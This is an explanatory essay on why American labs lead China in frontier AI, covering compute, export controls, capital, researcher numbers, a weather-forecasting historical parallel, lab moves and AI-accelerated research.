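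### Where the strongest models came from in late 2026

American companies made the strongest models. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166. All three companies had released newer models by early December.

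Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four months on Epoch's index and 4.4 months when measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It had been doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, and they would catch up if both trends continued. The lag is longer still in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart report that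 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

People who use the models for real work disagree about how much the gap matters. When Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and the earlier Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue.

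These comparisons cover only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that American companies use stronger models internally, so the true gap is probably wider. Chinese companies may also have stronger models they haven't released, though there is less evidence of this.

### Why China trails with more researchers

The number of able researchers does not by itself decide which country leads in AI. China employs 41% of the authors at NeurIPS and the United States 34%, but American companies came to dominate the field. China has led in papers for much longer. By Hung's count, its share of the world's AI papers overtook the American share between 2005 and 2006, several years before the deep-learning breakthrough in Toronto, and it has recently had the largest share of highly cited papers too.

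Keeping researchers at home doesn't guarantee a lead either. The Carnegie Endowment puts South Korea's retention rate at 77%, second only to the American rate of 89% and above China's 69%, but South Korea has no frontier lab.

The American advantage in compute is much larger than China's advantage in researchers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. Epoch identified only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so the true ratio may not be five to one, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for China to be ahead.

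Export controls are one reason for the difference. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the US government restricted those too. It has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than any China could then legally buy, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

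Chinese developers blame the shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to the use of less computing power in training. A month later Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that Chinese companies needed most of their chips to serve customers, which left few for research. Both companies would benefit from looser export controls, which gave them a reason to blame chips, but they had little reason to advertise weaknesses in their own products.

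Capital probably matters as much. Private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, though that figure leaves out Chinese state funds. Meta alone spent about $72 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, had promised about $53 billion over three years.

Revenue now pays for much of the expansion. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies use this revenue to buy chips, which let them build better models that bring in more revenue. A company that publishes its model's weights benefits less from this cycle, because other firms can run the model and keep what their customers pay.

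But chips and money have not been enough to put a company in the lead. Meta and xAI own some of the world's largest data centres, yet neither made any of the five leading models on Epoch's October list. Amazon, the largest cloud company, trailed Moonshot by 84 days in Raschka's comparison, though Ergo may not be its best model. Good engineers can evidently make up for some missing chips, since DeepSeek trained the base of its R1 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's slower chips for China, far fewer than its American competitors were using.

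Counting researchers also treats all specialisms as equally useful. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, mapped about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that countries tend to move into subjects close to those in which they are already strong. China was strong in computer vision by the 2000s, while the United States developed an advantage in language research in the 2010s. The United States may have had more of the right specialists when language models became prominent.

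So compute is a good explanation of China's position, but not the only one. American companies had several times as much compute and far more capital, yet were only three to seven months ahead. Chinese developers can read published methods and train their own models partly on the outputs of American models, so catching up takes far fewer resources than leading would.

### People and machines in weather forecasting

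Meteorologists went through a similar race after the Second World War, when they began to calculate the weather by computer instead of relying on forecasters' judgement. They took measurements of the atmosphere and used the equations of physics to calculate how it would change. In 1950 an American-led team tried this on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate, which was too slow to be useful, but a faster machine would clearly make the method practical. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) compares what five countries did next.

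| Country | First computer for weather forecasting | First regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 |

Japan had researchers in the field before it had a fast computer. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University published its first papers on the subject in 1950, although many of the students had to support themselves by working as private tutors. The group used a slow computer built from electrical relays. The national weather agency bought an IBM 704 in 1959 and began regular forecasts the same year. During the 1950s and early 1960s, almost a dozen of Syono's students emigrated to American universities because the agency had few jobs for them.

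Britain bought a computer in the same year as Japan and took six years longer to use it for regular forecasts. The British machine did about 300 calculations a second and Japan's IBM 704 about 12,000. Yang thinks the government's wish to support British computer makers probably held back the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The head of its research programme also preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere, which needed more computing power than it had. Regular forecasts began only when a new director, John Mason, overruled staff who wanted another six to twelve months.

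Sweden's early success owed a great deal to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a returning scientist who had run the meteorology departments at MIT and the University of Chicago before the Swedish government created a chair for him in Stockholm. Rossby invited his former colleagues to join him, and when the civilian weather service was sceptical, he persuaded the air force to pay for computer time. In September 1954 his team forecast the winds for a military exercise with 45,000 troops. But he could do this only because Sweden had built a computer, BESK, after learning in 1948 that American export controls would make it hard to buy one.

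Five countries are too few to say whether researchers or computers mattered more. The close match between the dates in the table is partly to be expected, since no service could make daily forecasts without a computer. The British delay is more informative because it shows that a weak computer and hesitant managers could delay a country with plenty of expertise by several years.

In the 1960s the United States relaxed its export controls, and competition from IBM helped to destroy the young Swedish computer industry. This may matter for China, because the current controls protect Chinese chip makers such as Huawei from Nvidia, even though they hinder Chinese AI developers.

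### Moves between laboratories

Several frontier labs are American, so a researcher who moves between them can change which lab leads without changing which country leads. The clearest case is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 but stayed in the United States. Less than six years later, the two companies shared first place on Epoch's index.

John Jumper made a similar move more recently. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to the newsletter Turing Post, Google transferred Jumper to a team trying to catch up in AI coding, and within months he left for Anthropic with two colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. All three went from one American company to another. Britain had more at stake, because DeepMind is based in London and researchers who change employer may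 also change country.

Nobody can say how much the move changed either company's models, and the ranking often shifts for other reasons. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three labs again after the company released its first large model in seven months. The model matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index and scored 23 points higher than Google's previous large model.

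Such moves can still help or harm a country a little. A researcher may do better work in a lab with more chips, and California law lets most employees join a competitor, which spreads good methods quickly. But bidding wars can break up productive teams. A country's relative position changes much more when a researcher leaves for a rival country's company, as Wu Yonghui did when he moved from Google to ByteDance.

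### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which could change how much the number of researchers in a country matters. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

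The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

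METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would have progressed twice as fast as before with AI's help and 1.2 times as fast without it. AI would then have made the company's research about two thirds more productive.

Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier work is unknown. Lorica still considers the main finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

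By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved. In late November, however, lab chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

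Both statements could be true. AI may have helped with many steps while some other step still limited the overall pace, or the help may have grown between the two statements. A chief executive promoting new products also has reasons to describe that help more enthusiastically than a safety report would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes mixed results at that company, where agents speed up research but perform unevenly.

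Some of the disagreement arises because people measure different things. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa infers that AI coding tools at least double what a researcher there achieves, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half planning experiments, and every experiment needed a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could run only twice as many experiments and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that researchers are using code in new ways, perhaps by testing ideas they once had to think through. But some of the extra code may be worth little. One reply to Kwa describes a team that could test many more product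 ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

If AI takes over most of this work, labs may need fewer people. A country short of researchers could then replace some of them with chips, and turning away foreign students would do less damage to its AI capability. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. On that timetable, the doctoral students American universities turned away in 2025 would have graduated too late to matter. But the extrapolation relies on one company's internal figures. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that the experts they brought together in July 2025 could not agree whether full automation was coming at all.

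AI could also make a small number of people more important. When one researcher directs hundreds of agents, the quality of that researcher's ideas affects more work, so losing someone with sound ideas does more harm. This fits the evidence from 2026 better. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. When Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, they did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Meta's offer to Matt Deitke also suggests that labs consider a few people extremely valuable.

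In that case, a country would lose little AI capability by admitting fewer ordinary programmers, but it could lose a great deal by keeping out one of those few people early in their career.

AI-assisted research also raises the value of compute, because the agents run on the same scarce chips as the models they help to improve. That favours the United States. If the pace of progress at the leading American labs has doubled, a lead of 93 days is worth about six months of progress at the old pace. Chinese companies also have capable coding agents and presumably get some of the same help, but they have fewer chips to run them on.
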